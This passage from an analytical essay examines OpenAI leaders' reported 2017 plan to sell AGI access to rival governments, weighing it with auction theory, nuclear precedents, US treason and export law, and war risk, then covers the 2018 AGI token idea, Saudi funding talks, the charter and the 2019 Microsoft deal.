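Selling to everyone requires less dramatic threats, since the developer only has to serve the states that pay and exclude the rest. But exclusion is hard to maintain, because once AGI existed and the first buyer had paid, another customer would cost the developer little and might bring in billions. A state could therefore refuse in 2017, wait to see whether the system worked, and buy access later. Waiting would be dangerous only if a rival's short lead did lasting damage, or if earlier buyers had obtained the right to keep latecomers out.

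Resale would weaken the threats further. The 2005 survey by Jehiel and Moldovanu includes a model in which each owner can resell the object until a fixed deadline, and nobody can make binding promises about later sales. The same buyer ends up with the object whoever owns it first, so paying to influence who gets it first achieves little. AI model weights are even harder to control, because a buyer can pass on a copy and keep its own.

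The seller would also have to guess what each state was willing to pay. In a second version of Jehiel and colleagues' model, only the buyers know how much they would gain and how much harm they would do to others. The seller can learn about a buyer's gain from its offer, but not about the harm, because the harm to others does not affect what the buyer offers. The seller therefore has to rely on the average harm and may supply an unusually dangerous buyer by mistake.

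In one example, there are two buyers whose gains and harms are random numbers between 0 and 1. The seller expects to earn about 1.11 and collects something even from buyers who have no chance of getting the object. It sells only if at least one buyer values the object at three quarters or more, whereas the cut-off would be one half without the harms. Rivalry can therefore be profitable even when the seller knows only the odds of different gains and harms, but in 2017 nobody could have put sensible odds on the value of AGI or the harm it might do.

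### Whether the buyers could hold together

The buyers could also agree not to pay. If all three states in the example boycott the seller, each loses nothing instead of losing 20, 15 or 10. Jehiel and colleagues consider such a boycott unstable if its members cannot pay one another, because one of them could defect and buy the object for slightly less than it is worth to that state. Under their rules, the defector gains only that small discount, which is a weak temptation. But a seller could offer a larger discount, and each member would also have to worry that another would defect first.

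If the buyers can compensate one another, they can always find an agreement that leaves them all better off than the seller's scheme would, unless one of them values the object very highly. But if the seller anticipates the agreement, it can design a new scheme that tempts some of them to break it. Jehiel and Moldovanu illustrate how hard cooperation can be with South Korea's choice of a builder for its high-speed railway. The French and German governments urged GEC-Alsthom and Siemens to join forces against a Japanese group, but both companies refused.

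States have some advantages over companies when colluding against a seller. Competition law does not forbid them to collude, they have embassies and intelligence services, and they deal with one another for decades, so they can punish a broken promise later. But no court can enforce their agreements, and in 2017 the United States, China and Russia had little trust in one another. Still, refusing to pay one small laboratory would have been much easier than disarming, since no state would have had to give up anything it already had. The United States could also have stopped the sale alone.

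### Seizure and independent development

The model treats the seller as independent of its buyers, but OpenAI was an American organisation with American staff and computers. If the United States could forbid any export of AGI, it would no longer have to fear a sale to China or Russia, and the worst harm it could suffer in the three-state example would fall from 20 to zero. If it also forbade OpenAI to take money from either country, it would be the only customer and would pay at most 10. The United States could therefore cut OpenAI's revenue from 45 to 10 without seizing the system.

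Brockman and Sutskever reportedly favoured an early sale because a government might take over the laboratory. That possibility also gives a government a reason not to pay. A state that could take the system later would pay only for a head start. Foreign states would worry that Washington might take over the laboratory and cancel their claims, so China and Russia would have demanded a large discount or a copy of the weights on their own soil.

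States could have built AGI themselves or backed another laboratory instead of buying access from OpenAI. Google already had far more chips than OpenAI. Paying OpenAI to withhold AGI from China would have protected the United States only if China could not get it elsewhere, and China already had its own plan to lead in AI. Competition would have reduced the price of access, because no state would knowingly pay OpenAI more than the cost of building an equally good system itself. OpenAI could have charged for a few years' lead, if it had one, but not for permanent control.

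### Paying for a product that did not exist

Unlike Ukraine's missiles, OpenAI's AGI did not exist. If every state in the example gave OpenAI a one in ten chance of success, all the gains and harms would shrink to a tenth, and the seller's maximum earnings would fall from 45 to 4.5. Doubt alone would not have made the plan worthless. If each unit stood for a billion dollars and the states saw only a 1% chance of success, the seller could still earn up to $450 million in the model, three times what Brockman thought OpenAI could use in 2018.

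A more serious difficulty is that the buyers' money would help create the danger. Suppose that OpenAI needs 6 to build AGI and asks two states for 3 each. If one refuses, OpenAI cannot build it, and neither state has anything to fear. The prisoner's dilemma then disappears, because refusing costs nothing, while paying costs 3 and brings no advantage once both states have access. To restore the dilemma, OpenAI has to persuade each state that it will succeed without that state's money.

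OpenAI could have fairly argued that one government's refusal might not stop the project, since Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which any one great power could afford. But by making this argument, OpenAI would also have told each government that it could afford its own AGI project.

OpenAI could probably have raised some money from one government on ordinary terms in 2017. A $150 million research contract would have been small for the Pentagon and would not have required anyone to believe a threat. OpenAI was much less likely to raise the larger sums that rivalry might bring in, because at least two hostile powers would have had to trust the same American nonprofit to build something unprecedented, believe they could not get it elsewhere, and expect Washington to allow the sale.

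### The nuclear precedents

Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* reports that Hedley summed up Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" It is unclear what "worked" meant. Fear of a rival led the United States and the Soviet Union to spend enormous sums on nuclear weapons, but both funded their own programmes, and neither bought its bomb from an independent seller. This precedent suggests that great powers afraid of a rival would rather develop AGI themselves than buy it.

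Ukraine is a better precedent, at least for being paid not to sell. After the Soviet Union broke up, 176 intercontinental missiles remained on its territory. Jehiel and colleagues report that Russia and the United States had no use for these old weapons but feared their spread, and that several countries, some in the Middle East, wanted nuclear material or complete weapons. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and began to dismantle its arsenal. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling and another $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

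These payments resemble the case in which the seller keeps the object and collects from those who fear its sale. But the article reports no Ukrainian threat to sell the weapons, and fear of a sale was only one motive. Russia and the United States also wanted Ukraine not to have the missiles, and Ukraine had good reasons to give them up. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, and by one estimate, maintaining a working arsenal would have cost more than $5 billion a year, far more than the roughly $1.8 billion Ukraine received in aid and debt relief. Ukraine also received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

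The article's other example is a missile agreement in which China promised not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China. Here too, the seller was a sovereign state with an existing product, while OpenAI had neither advantage. OpenAI would also have struggled to prove it had kept a promise not to sell, because inspectors can count destroyed missiles but cannot easily show that nobody has copied a file.

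Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who helped build his country's nuclear bomb, ran a network that sold nuclear technology. From the late 1980s until it was exposed in 2003 and 2004, the network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs or equipment for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Libya also received a warhead design. A seller can therefore find several governments willing to pay for the means to build a weapon of mass destruction, and selling to one need not prevent sales to another.

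Khan's customers wanted the technology for themselves and were not bidding against one another. They bought it secretly, so the states that most feared the sales had no chance to pay to prevent them. The countries plan could not have worked in secret, because each power had to know that its rivals might buy. OpenAI would have had to tell the US government about the danger, and that government was also the one best placed to stop the sale.

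## The objections raised in 2017 and the replies to them

Several people at OpenAI thought the countries plan was wrong even if it could raise money, but their recorded objections are short. Nobody at OpenAI has published a defence of the plan, so any reply has to start from the reasons reporters attribute to Brockman and Sutskever, with support from later writing on AI and international security.

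### The case for balanced access

The plan is easiest to defend as a sale to all five permanent members of the Security Council on equal terms. This defence assumes that somebody would build AGI whether or not OpenAI did. In 2017 Google was the company most likely to build it. Musk testified in 2026 that when he and Altman agreed to start OpenAI, Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Google succeeded first, AGI would belong to one company, or to the United States if the government took Google over.

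*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why it could be dangerous for one state to have sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond AGI and is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That state could speed up all its later military research. It might gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. If five powers received the same system at the same time, none would have this advantage over the other four.

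Such a balance might also be stable. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear powers' ability to destroy one another. A first strike that reliably disarmed a well-prepared rival would be extremely complicated and impossible to rehearse. The defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

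Fearon's argument makes Brockman's choice of nuclear powers look more sensible, but it removes much of the reason for the sale. If nuclear weapons would protect China from an America with AGI, China would not need its own AGI to be safe from invasion. The case for balanced access is strongest if AGI is powerful enough to make a monopoly intolerable, but not so powerful that its owners could disarm one another. Nobody in 2017 could have known whether AGI would fall in that range.

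The fear of Google is a weaker argument. It justified raising money, but not raising it from China and Russia, since the founders could also look for investors. The argument also assumes that the world would be safer with OpenAI ahead than with Google ahead, which would have been harder to defend if OpenAI had been prepared to sell AGI to Putin.

### Arming dangerous governments

Hedley objected by asking, "what if we sold it to Putin?" (quoted from the New Yorker in Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*). By his account, the executives accepted that AGI might be enormously destructive, so they could not reply that the product was harmless.

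Supporters of the proposal could have answered that Putin would gain no advantage over his main rivals, who would have the same system. Russia could already destroy any country with nuclear weapons, and it might build or steal AGI if it could not buy access. A sale would at least let OpenAI set conditions, such as offering AGI only over the internet and refusing dangerous requests.

This reply covers only the five buyers. By 2017 Russia had occupied Crimea for three years, and Ukraine had neither nuclear weapons nor a permanent seat on the Security Council. American AGI might have deterred a Russian attack on the United States, but Ukraine would have faced a stronger Russia alone. The buyers' own citizens would have had no protection either. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and a balance between governments would not prevent that.

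More buyers would also mean more places from which the system could leak. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI helping individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If OpenAI gave five governments the model weights, a thief would need to break into only one of them. Giving them access over the internet would be safer, but a great power that had paid billions would hardly want an American company reading its requests and deciding which to refuse.

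### Disloyalty and the law in 2017

Amodei's reported view that the sale was tantamount to treason was almost certainly wrong as a legal claim, because the United States was not at war with Russia or China. The US Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or adhering to its enemies by giving them aid and comfort. An enemy here is a country or group with which the United States is in a declared or actual war, according to *Sorry, Donald Trump Jr. is Not a Traitor*, a July 2017 article from UC Davis School of Law.

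Courts have applied this limit even to help for very hostile governments. Vladeck (2017), a law professor, describes a Second World War case in which the judge rejected the parts of a treason charge about work for Nazi Germany between 1933 and 1940, because Germany became an enemy only in December 1941. In the 1950s the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for spying for the Soviet Union, but the charge was espionage rather than treason. Carlton Larson, an expert on treason law, said in 2018 that Donald Trump could give Putin the nuclear codes without committing treason, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Larson comments on treason for Washington Post, PRI, other media*. 99% Invisible (2018), a podcast, explained that helping China would not count as treason merely because its interests sometimes clash with America's.

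A prosecutor would also have to prove intent to betray the country, as the National Constitution Center explains. That would be difficult if OpenAI had openly offered the United States the same product.

Export law was a more serious obstacle, though it had large gaps in 2017. *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, listed neural networks and other kinds of AI among technologies that the United States had controlled only for embargoed countries, countries it considered supporters of terrorism, and certain restricted uses and users. China and Russia were not under a full trade embargo or on the terrorism list. The rules also exempted "fundamental research", which would have helped OpenAI to share published findings but not to sell a secret system.

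Military customers faced stricter US rules. According to the Federal Register (2020), exporters had needed a licence since 2007 to supply certain listed items for military use in China, and since 2014 to supply them for military use or to military users in Russia. "Military users" included intelligence agencies and national police. The bureau received only two or three such applications a year and thought exporters expected it to refuse them.

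Until officials extended the rule to military users in 2020, its application to China depended only on how the buyer would use the item. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it needed no licence to sell AGI to a Chinese health ministry. The argument would have been weak, since a system that can do most intellectual work can also do military work. But the rule covered only the items on its list, and it is unclear whether AGI would have matched any of them. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article prompted by a client who wanted to license an AI program to a Russian company, found few if any legal barriers to exporting AI before January 2020.

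Officials could have closed these gaps quickly. According to the law firm Akin Gump (2020), they had been able since 2012 to impose temporary controls on any unlisted item that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. In January 2020 they used this power to control software for training neural networks to analyse geographical images, requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. AGI would have been a much more obvious candidate for such controls.

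OpenAI would have been selling a claim on a future system, so the law on the day of delivery would have mattered more than the law in 2017. In August 2018, Congress authorised export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. If officials put a technology in this class, exporters would need at least a licence to supply it to any country under a US embargo. That included China, which had been under a US arms embargo since 1989. OpenAI might therefore have taken China's money legally and then been unable to deliver, and delivery might even have become treason if the two countries had gone to war in the meantime.

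Amodei may not have meant treason in the legal sense. According to the UC Davis article on Trump's son, American law has no good word for conduct that betrays the country without meeting the definition of treason. A defender of the plan could answer that OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity, not the United States. But OpenAI depended on American law, staff and infrastructure, and Americans would have borne much of the risk. The charge of disloyalty would have been much weaker if OpenAI had first asked the US government for permission. The published accounts do not say whether anyone proposed doing so.

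### How a sale could lead to war

Hedley objected that the plan might cause a war between great powers. He did not explain how in his published remarks, but later work on AGI suggests several ways.

A state that expected its rival to receive AGI first might attack before delivery. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that such a state might feel it had to strike first. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them could be enough to prompt an attack.

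Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer a rival's attempt at AI dominance with sabotage, which could start with covert cyberattacks and extend to strikes on data centres. A state that lost the bidding for OpenAI's system might prefer wrecking it to living with the result. But OpenAI's computers were in the United States, so a Chinese or Russian strike on them would have been an attack on American soil.

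Haste could also lead to war, because a serious accident in a rushed AI project could look like an attack. Amodei objected that the plan would worsen an arms race, and Brundage argues that such rivalry encourages companies and states to neglect safety and security. States that paid OpenAI would have had reason to hurry it, and those that distrusted it to speed up their own projects.

The best reply is that sharing AGI could reassure states. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might persuade a state not to attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states do not know what their rivals can do, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. A public contract promising all five powers the same system on the same day would have removed some of that uncertainty.

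A sale in 2017 would also have created new doubts, because the powers would have had to wait years for delivery and each would have wondered whether another had secretly arranged to receive the system early. OpenAI had a financial reason not to reassure them, since fear of exclusion would have made them pay. Competitive bidding would have increased the risk of war, though a contract with equal terms, a fixed price and outside inspection might have reduced it.

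### Extortion or an ordinary arms sale

Clark described the plan as one that makes it dangerous not to pay. Such a plan resembles extortion, in which someone threatens harm and charges the victim to avoid it. But many ordinary sales also depend on fear. When a company sells fighter jets to one country, a neighbour may feel less safe and buy jets too, so the company profits from the fear its first sale caused.

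An arms maker that sells jets to one country does not usually invite a neighbouring country to pay for cancelling the sale. It also needs its government's permission to export, so someone other than the seller can consider the effect on the region. The neighbour can often buy similar jets elsewhere. Under the countries plan, OpenAI would have chosen the buyers itself, and it hoped to have a product that nobody else could supply.

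Brockman and Sutskever could have replied that they were only giving a truthful warning. If AGI was coming anyway, a government that ignored it would be in danger whatever OpenAI did, and there is nothing wrong with offering help against a real danger. This reply is fair about AGI in general. But OpenAI would have controlled whether it sold its own system to a state's rival, so it would have been doing more than warning about a danger it could prevent.

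OpenAI might have had a legal right to make each sale, but the sales could still have been wrong. A blackmailer, for example, may have a legal right to publish a secret but still does wrong by demanding money to keep quiet.

Whether the comparison with extortion is accurate therefore depends largely on terms that OpenAI apparently never settled. If OpenAI had divided Sutskever's upper estimate of $10 billion for hardware equally among five powers, each would have owed $2 billion, and a state that refused would have gone without access. That state might have felt pressure to join, like the neighbour in the arms sale, but OpenAI would not have been punishing it. The comparison would be accurate if OpenAI had threatened to supply the worst enemy of any state that refused to pay.

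### A private nonprofit and the balance of power

The founders said that AGI should benefit humanity. Both Musk and Altman have said they did not want any one person to control it, according to SecurityWeek. Brockman and Sutskever relied on the same principle in September 2017 when they refused to give Musk control of the proposed company. Within a few months they were reportedly discussing which governments should have AGI, a decision that could affect everyone and that no public body had asked them to make. Of the recorded objections, Amodei's warning about moral legitimacy comes closest to addressing this.

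Selling AGI to states would have given away more than selling shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported Musk's testimony that the for-profit company he had been willing to accept would have had limited profits and would have ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out". Under the countries plan, states' claims would have begun at about the time investors' claims on that company ended.

In OpenAI's defence, any organisation that built AGI would have to decide who could use it, and keeping it to itself would also affect the balance of power. Sharing it among five governments would spread control more widely than giving it to one company's board. Those governments ruled about a quarter of the world's people, but Chinese and Russian citizens could not freely choose their rulers, and the other three-quarters of humanity would have had no share.

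OpenAI could at least have consulted more widely. According to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, Brockman argued in early 2016 that AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters. The accounts of the countries plan mention no consultation with the public or the US government, so the plan as reported met neither standard. Hedley's proposal for an international body would have given the decision to people with a better claim to make it, but it offered OpenAI no money.

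### Selling only to Washington or its allies

If OpenAI sells only to the United States, the objections about disloyalty and exports no longer apply. Sales to allies would probably cause little public anger, but they could still need official permission. The 2020 software control, for example, applied to every country except Canada.

The risk of war might be greater if only the United States were due to receive AGI, because China and Russia would then have exactly the reason for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Adding American allies would give more countries access but still exclude China and Russia. Anyone who opposed the countries plan because it could cause a war should therefore have had doubts about an exclusive American sale too. This is probably the best argument in Brockman's favour.

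Whether selling AI to a state is coercive depends on how the seller makes its case. Altman's reported warning to US intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project pressured Washington without threatening to sell to anyone else. If the warning was false, Altman misled a buyer, which is a different wrong from extortion.

A government can also be dangerous at home. Amodei reportedly thought a sale to Russia and China close to treason, but his later company, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its AI. By the time of the Wall Street Journal's article, Anthropic was suing the Trump administration, which had barred it from doing business with the Pentagon. Still, American voters, courts and legislators can restrain their government in ways that Russians and Chinese cannot restrain theirs. The US government also has legal authority over an American laboratory,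 so selling to it would raise fewer doubts about OpenAI's mandate, although foreigners would still have no say.

### What the threat to resign achieved

OpenAI dropped the plan only after employees talked of leaving, so the arguments against it were not enough on their own. Hedley's guess that Altman worried more about losing staff than about war is plausible, because losing staff was certain and would have happened soon, while war was a remote risk that would have fallen mostly on people outside the company.

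The employees were in a strong position because OpenAI was small and relied on a few talented researchers. Its leaders told the staff about the plan before approaching any government, so the staff had time to object. They also did not need to persuade Brockman that he was wrong. No regulator or court was involved, and the public would not hear of the plan for years, so the staff were probably the only people who could stop it at that stage.

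Amodei still had leverage after the plan ended. In early 2018 he agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job, which Amodei felt conflicted with the promise. Employees who win a concession by threatening to leave may not be able to enforce it.

Departures at OpenAI have not always had this effect. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained by that August. He told Fortune (2024) that people were "individually giving up", with no coordination, while the company kept moving towards commercial products. OpenAI was by then much larger and richer than in 2017. The safety researchers also left one by one over a general change of direction, whereas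 the employees in 2017 objected together to a single proposal and could still threaten to leave.

Even in 2017, the employees' threat to leave may not have been decisive, because the plan had no known buyer, product or price and might have collapsed anyway. If a government had already offered $1 billion, executives might have ignored the same protest. Employees also don't always use this power for the public good. They can threaten to leave over pay, or because a safety rule slows their work, and executives have the same reason to give in.

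## 2018 to 2019: a token for AGI time, Saudi money and the Microsoft deal

After dropping the countries plan around the end of 2017, OpenAI's leaders still had no source for the billions of dollars they expected to need. In January 2018 they considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public. Later that year Altman wondered about taking Saudi state money, and in 2019 OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft.

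### The weekend at the Hotel Bel-Air

In January 2018 Altman held an "A.G.I. weekend" at the Hotel Bel-Air in Los Angeles. According to Farrow and Marantz, the guests included at least seven billionaires, the United Arab Emirates' AI minister Omar Al Olama, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about superintelligence. Those who worried about safety expected to discuss how society might prepare for AGI, while the investors expected to hear pitches.

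Altman spoke last. His slides described a global cryptocurrency "redeemable for the attention of the AGI". The tokens would buy time on OpenAI's servers, which people everywhere would want once AGI was as useful as possible and "anti-evil". He asked the audience on one slide to hold their laughter until the end, and said on another that he wanted as many people as possible on the "good" team.

Farrow and Marantz thought the plan looked like a cash grab presented as a safety measure. But a serious argument for it is that if millions of people held tokens, no single company or government would decide who could use AGI, and OpenAI would not have to choose among the great powers, as it would have under the countries plan.

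If Al Olama stayed for the last talk, at least one member of a foreign government heard OpenAI's chief fundraiser propose selling claims on AGI. None of the accounts of the countries plan mentions anyone from a foreign government hearing such a proposal.

### How the token would have worked

OpenAI planned to sell the token through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a project sells newly created digital tokens to the public. ICOs were at their most popular when Altman spoke. Startups had raised billions through them under unclear rules, and promoters presented them as a faster alternative to venture capital, according to CoinDesk's *Elon Musk once backed a $10 billion OpenAI ICO, internal notes show* (2026). Kubinec (2026), in *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin*, recalls that ICOs drew heavy speculation in the late 2010s and that many of the projects collapsed soon after raising money.

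A buyer would pay now for a claim on computing time that did not yet exist. Farrow and Marantz do not say how much time one token would have bought, so suppose it was one hour. Its price would then depend on what buyers expected an hour of AGI to be worth:

Price today = p × V ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance that OpenAI builds AGI and honours the token, V is the price of an hour of AGI at that point, T is the wait in years, and r is the yearly return buyers could get elsewhere. To raise $10 billion, OpenAI might sell a billion tokens at $10 each. If buyers expected to wait ten years, wanted 15% a year and gave OpenAI a one in ten chance, they would pay $10 only if they thought an hour would sell for about $405.

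Holders could also trade the tokens. If an impressive result persuaded traders that OpenAI's chances had doubled, the price would double to $20, years before anyone could use a token. This would attract buyers who had no interest in AGI and hoped only to resell at a profit.

The token appealed to OpenAI because holders would have no votes and no share of the profits. But OpenAI would have to provide the AGI time long after it had spent the money raised. If an hour of AGI cost $5 in electricity and chip wear, providing a billion hours would cost OpenAI $5 billion.

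### A state in the token market

Suppose a government wants 30% of these billion tokens. It buys 100 million in the original sale through front companies, for $1 billion. It then buys 200 million from other holders, and its purchases push the price steadily from $10 to $30. At an average of $20, these cost $4 billion. The government spends $5 billion in total, half of Sutskever's upper estimate for the hardware, and gets a claim on 300 million hours of AGI.

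That might give it much more than 30% of the early use. If OpenAI could supply 200 million hours a year and served holders in the order they asked, a government that redeemed its tokens at once, while speculators waited for a higher price, could take all of the first year's supply and half of the second's.

Even if OpenAI refused to sell to governments or to anyone it distrusted, and sold only to, say, American universities and pension funds, a government could offer those buyers more than they expected to gain by waiting. Some would accept, and the government would get its 300 million tokens. It would pay more for them, but the extra money would go to the universities and pension funds, not to OpenAI. This matches Jehiel and Moldovanu's result on resale.

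OpenAI could have kept some control by checking identities when holders redeemed their tokens, since the AGI would run on its own servers. A government barred from redeeming its tokens could still ask a friendly company to redeem them and pass on the answers, or leave them unused in the hope of keeping rivals from the AGI time they represented. Strict checks would also lower the price, because the buyers willing to pay most for AGI might be the ones OpenAI excluded.

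Rivalry between states could have pushed up the price as well. If the US government had seen China buying tokens, it might have bought some too. Under the countries plan, OpenAI would have collected the money that states spent because of this rivalry. In a token market, most of it would have gone to existing token holders, unless OpenAI had kept a large reserve to sell later.

In private notes quoted by Farrow and Marantz, Amodei called the idea "absurd on its face" and asked whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. Free resale would have allowed this. Amodei added that "in retrospect" the plan was one of many red flags about Altman that he should have taken more seriously. He evidently wrote this later, after his opinion of Altman had worsened, and it suggests that he was less alarmed in January 2018 than the notes make him sound.

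### Musk's change of mind

In January 2026, while preparing for Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI gave its version of what followed. It said that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed that OpenAI should raise $10 billion through a coin offering involving a for-profit subsidiary, and told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. By the end of the month he no longer supported the idea, and OpenAI had "soured on" it too.

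CoinDesk attributed Musk's early support to published call transcripts. But the notes in OpenAI's post date from September and November 2017, and OpenAI described the January events in its own words. The claim that Musk first agreed therefore comes from OpenAI, his opponent in court. The emails are consistent with the claim but do not confirm it.

On 21 January Altman wrote to Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects in the future", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The email does not list the concerns. Altman planned to tell the whole staff about the ICO the next day, stress confidentiality and ask for their views, because he thought their support mattered. About a month earlier, employees had talked of quitting over the countries plan, which may be why he consulted them early this time.

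Musk rejected the offering on 31 January, writing that it would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone associated with it, and that if something seems too good to be true, it is. He did not mention who might end up with the tokens. Kubinec reports that when a lawyer brought up the offering at the 2026 trial, Musk said of cryptocurrencies in general that some had merit but "most of them are scams".

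Brockman replied the same evening that Musk's decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking" and that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, give governments unbiased advice, and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" to build AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the countries plan, which he had reportedly promoted a few weeks before. He may have changed his mind after the staff rebelled. He was also writing to a donor he hoped to keep, so the email is weak evidence of what he had believed in December.

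Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him on 25 March that OpenAI had given up the coin offering, which she also called an "instrument to purchase compute in advance". Her phrase closely matches Altman's slides, so the offering was probably the token he had pitched at the hotel. Altman was by then considering raising money from four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. Although OpenAI had stopped trying to sell access to AGI directly, Zilis reported that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

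### Saudi money and the Neom board

Altman first met Mohammed bin Salman at a dinner in San Francisco in 2016, the year before bin Salman became Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Hedley told Farrow and Marantz that Altman afterwards called the prince a friend. In September 2018, according to Hedley's notes, Altman said he was trying to decide "if we would ever take tens of billions" from the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's state-owned investment fund. Even the smallest such sum would have exceeded Sutskever's estimate of what the hardware would cost.

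The next month, a Saudi hit squad strangled and dismembered Jamal Khashoggi, a Washington Post journalist who had criticised the Saudi government. Bin Salman reportedly ordered the killing, which he denies. A week after the murder, news came out that Altman had joined the advisory board of Neom, a futuristic city bin Salman planned to build in the desert.

Clark remembers telling Altman, "Sam, you cannot be on this board." By Clark's account, Altman at first defended his position and said that Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and adviser, had assured him that the Saudis were not responsible. Altman does not recall this, and Kushner says the two were not in contact at the time. Altman left the board as the evidence of bin Salman's role grew.

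An unnamed policy consultant told Farrow and Marantz that Altman still asked afterwards whether he could somehow get money from the prince. As the consultant remembers it, Altman wanted to know what would happen if he took the money, including whether export controls or sanctions would cause trouble, but did not ask whether taking it would be wrong.

Hedley's notes are the better evidence because he apparently wrote them at the time, but they record Altman thinking aloud rather than making an offer. Neither source covers what the fund would have received. It might have wanted only a financial return, as sovereign wealth funds usually do, but the reported question about export controls suggests Altman thought some technology might also go to Saudi Arabia, since a purely financial investment would not normally need an export licence. Farrow and Marantz report no Saudi investment in OpenAI from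 this period, though Altman sought Gulf money again from 2023.

If Altman had taken the money before the murder, OpenAI could have been bound to the Saudi government just as its staff wanted to cut ties. It could not have returned tens of billions of dollars after spending them on computers. A developer that sells a state a claim on future AI also has to guess how that state will behave in the years before delivery.

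### The charter and the capped-profit company

Amodei wrote in his notes that in this period "everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money". He wanted OpenAI to state what it would and would not do. In early 2018 he began drafting a charter, which OpenAI published that April.

The draft that Altman sent to Musk promised that OpenAI would use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said that OpenAI's main duty was to humanity. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

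The charter did not forbid sales to governments. An exclusive sale to one great power would have been hard to reconcile with its promise to avoid concentrating power, though a sale to five might not have been. The promise to help a rival would have caused more difficulty, because a state that had paid billions for OpenAI's AGI would have been unlikely to want OpenAI to close its own project and have its researchers work for a rival such as Google.

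The charter also left OpenAI short of money. Musk had left the board in February, and Hoffman put in more funds, according to Big Think's *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”*. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew fast. Musk answered that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company called OpenAI LP, which could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The cap for the first round was 100 times the money invested, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Hoffman and Khosla Ventures were among the first investors.

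The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to accept in writing that the charter came before their returns. Altman later wrote, in a message OpenAI published, that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

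Holden Karnofsky, a board member, argued that the arrangement seriously undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

The cap could reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. The kind of claim they held mattered more than the cap for control of AGI. These investors were owed money, whereas a token holder or a state under the countries plan would have been owed the use of AGI. In principle, OpenAI could pay its investors in full and still decide who used its systems.

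### What Microsoft got for its billion

In December 2018, Altman was already arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and by March 2019 he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars with an investor he did not name. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising pre-AGI technology. OpenAI later said that Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. The companies changed those terms in 2025.

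Microsoft also reportedly gained the power to block OpenAI from any merger, which OpenAI did not advertise. Amodei, who led the safety team and had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to protect the charter's promise to help a rival project, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found the new merger provision. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that it existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and another colleague had to confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

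Amodei told Farrow and Marantz that Microsoft's veto over mergers betrayed 80% of the charter, which is an exaggeration. Large investors often ask for a say over mergers, since a merger can destroy the value of their stake. The veto, as he described it, also would not have stopped OpenAI from ending its own project or sending researchers to help another lab. But it would have let Microsoft stop OpenAI from joining the other lab's project, which would have been the most complete form of help.

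| | Microsoft in 2019 | A state under the countries plan | A token holder |
|---|---|---|---|
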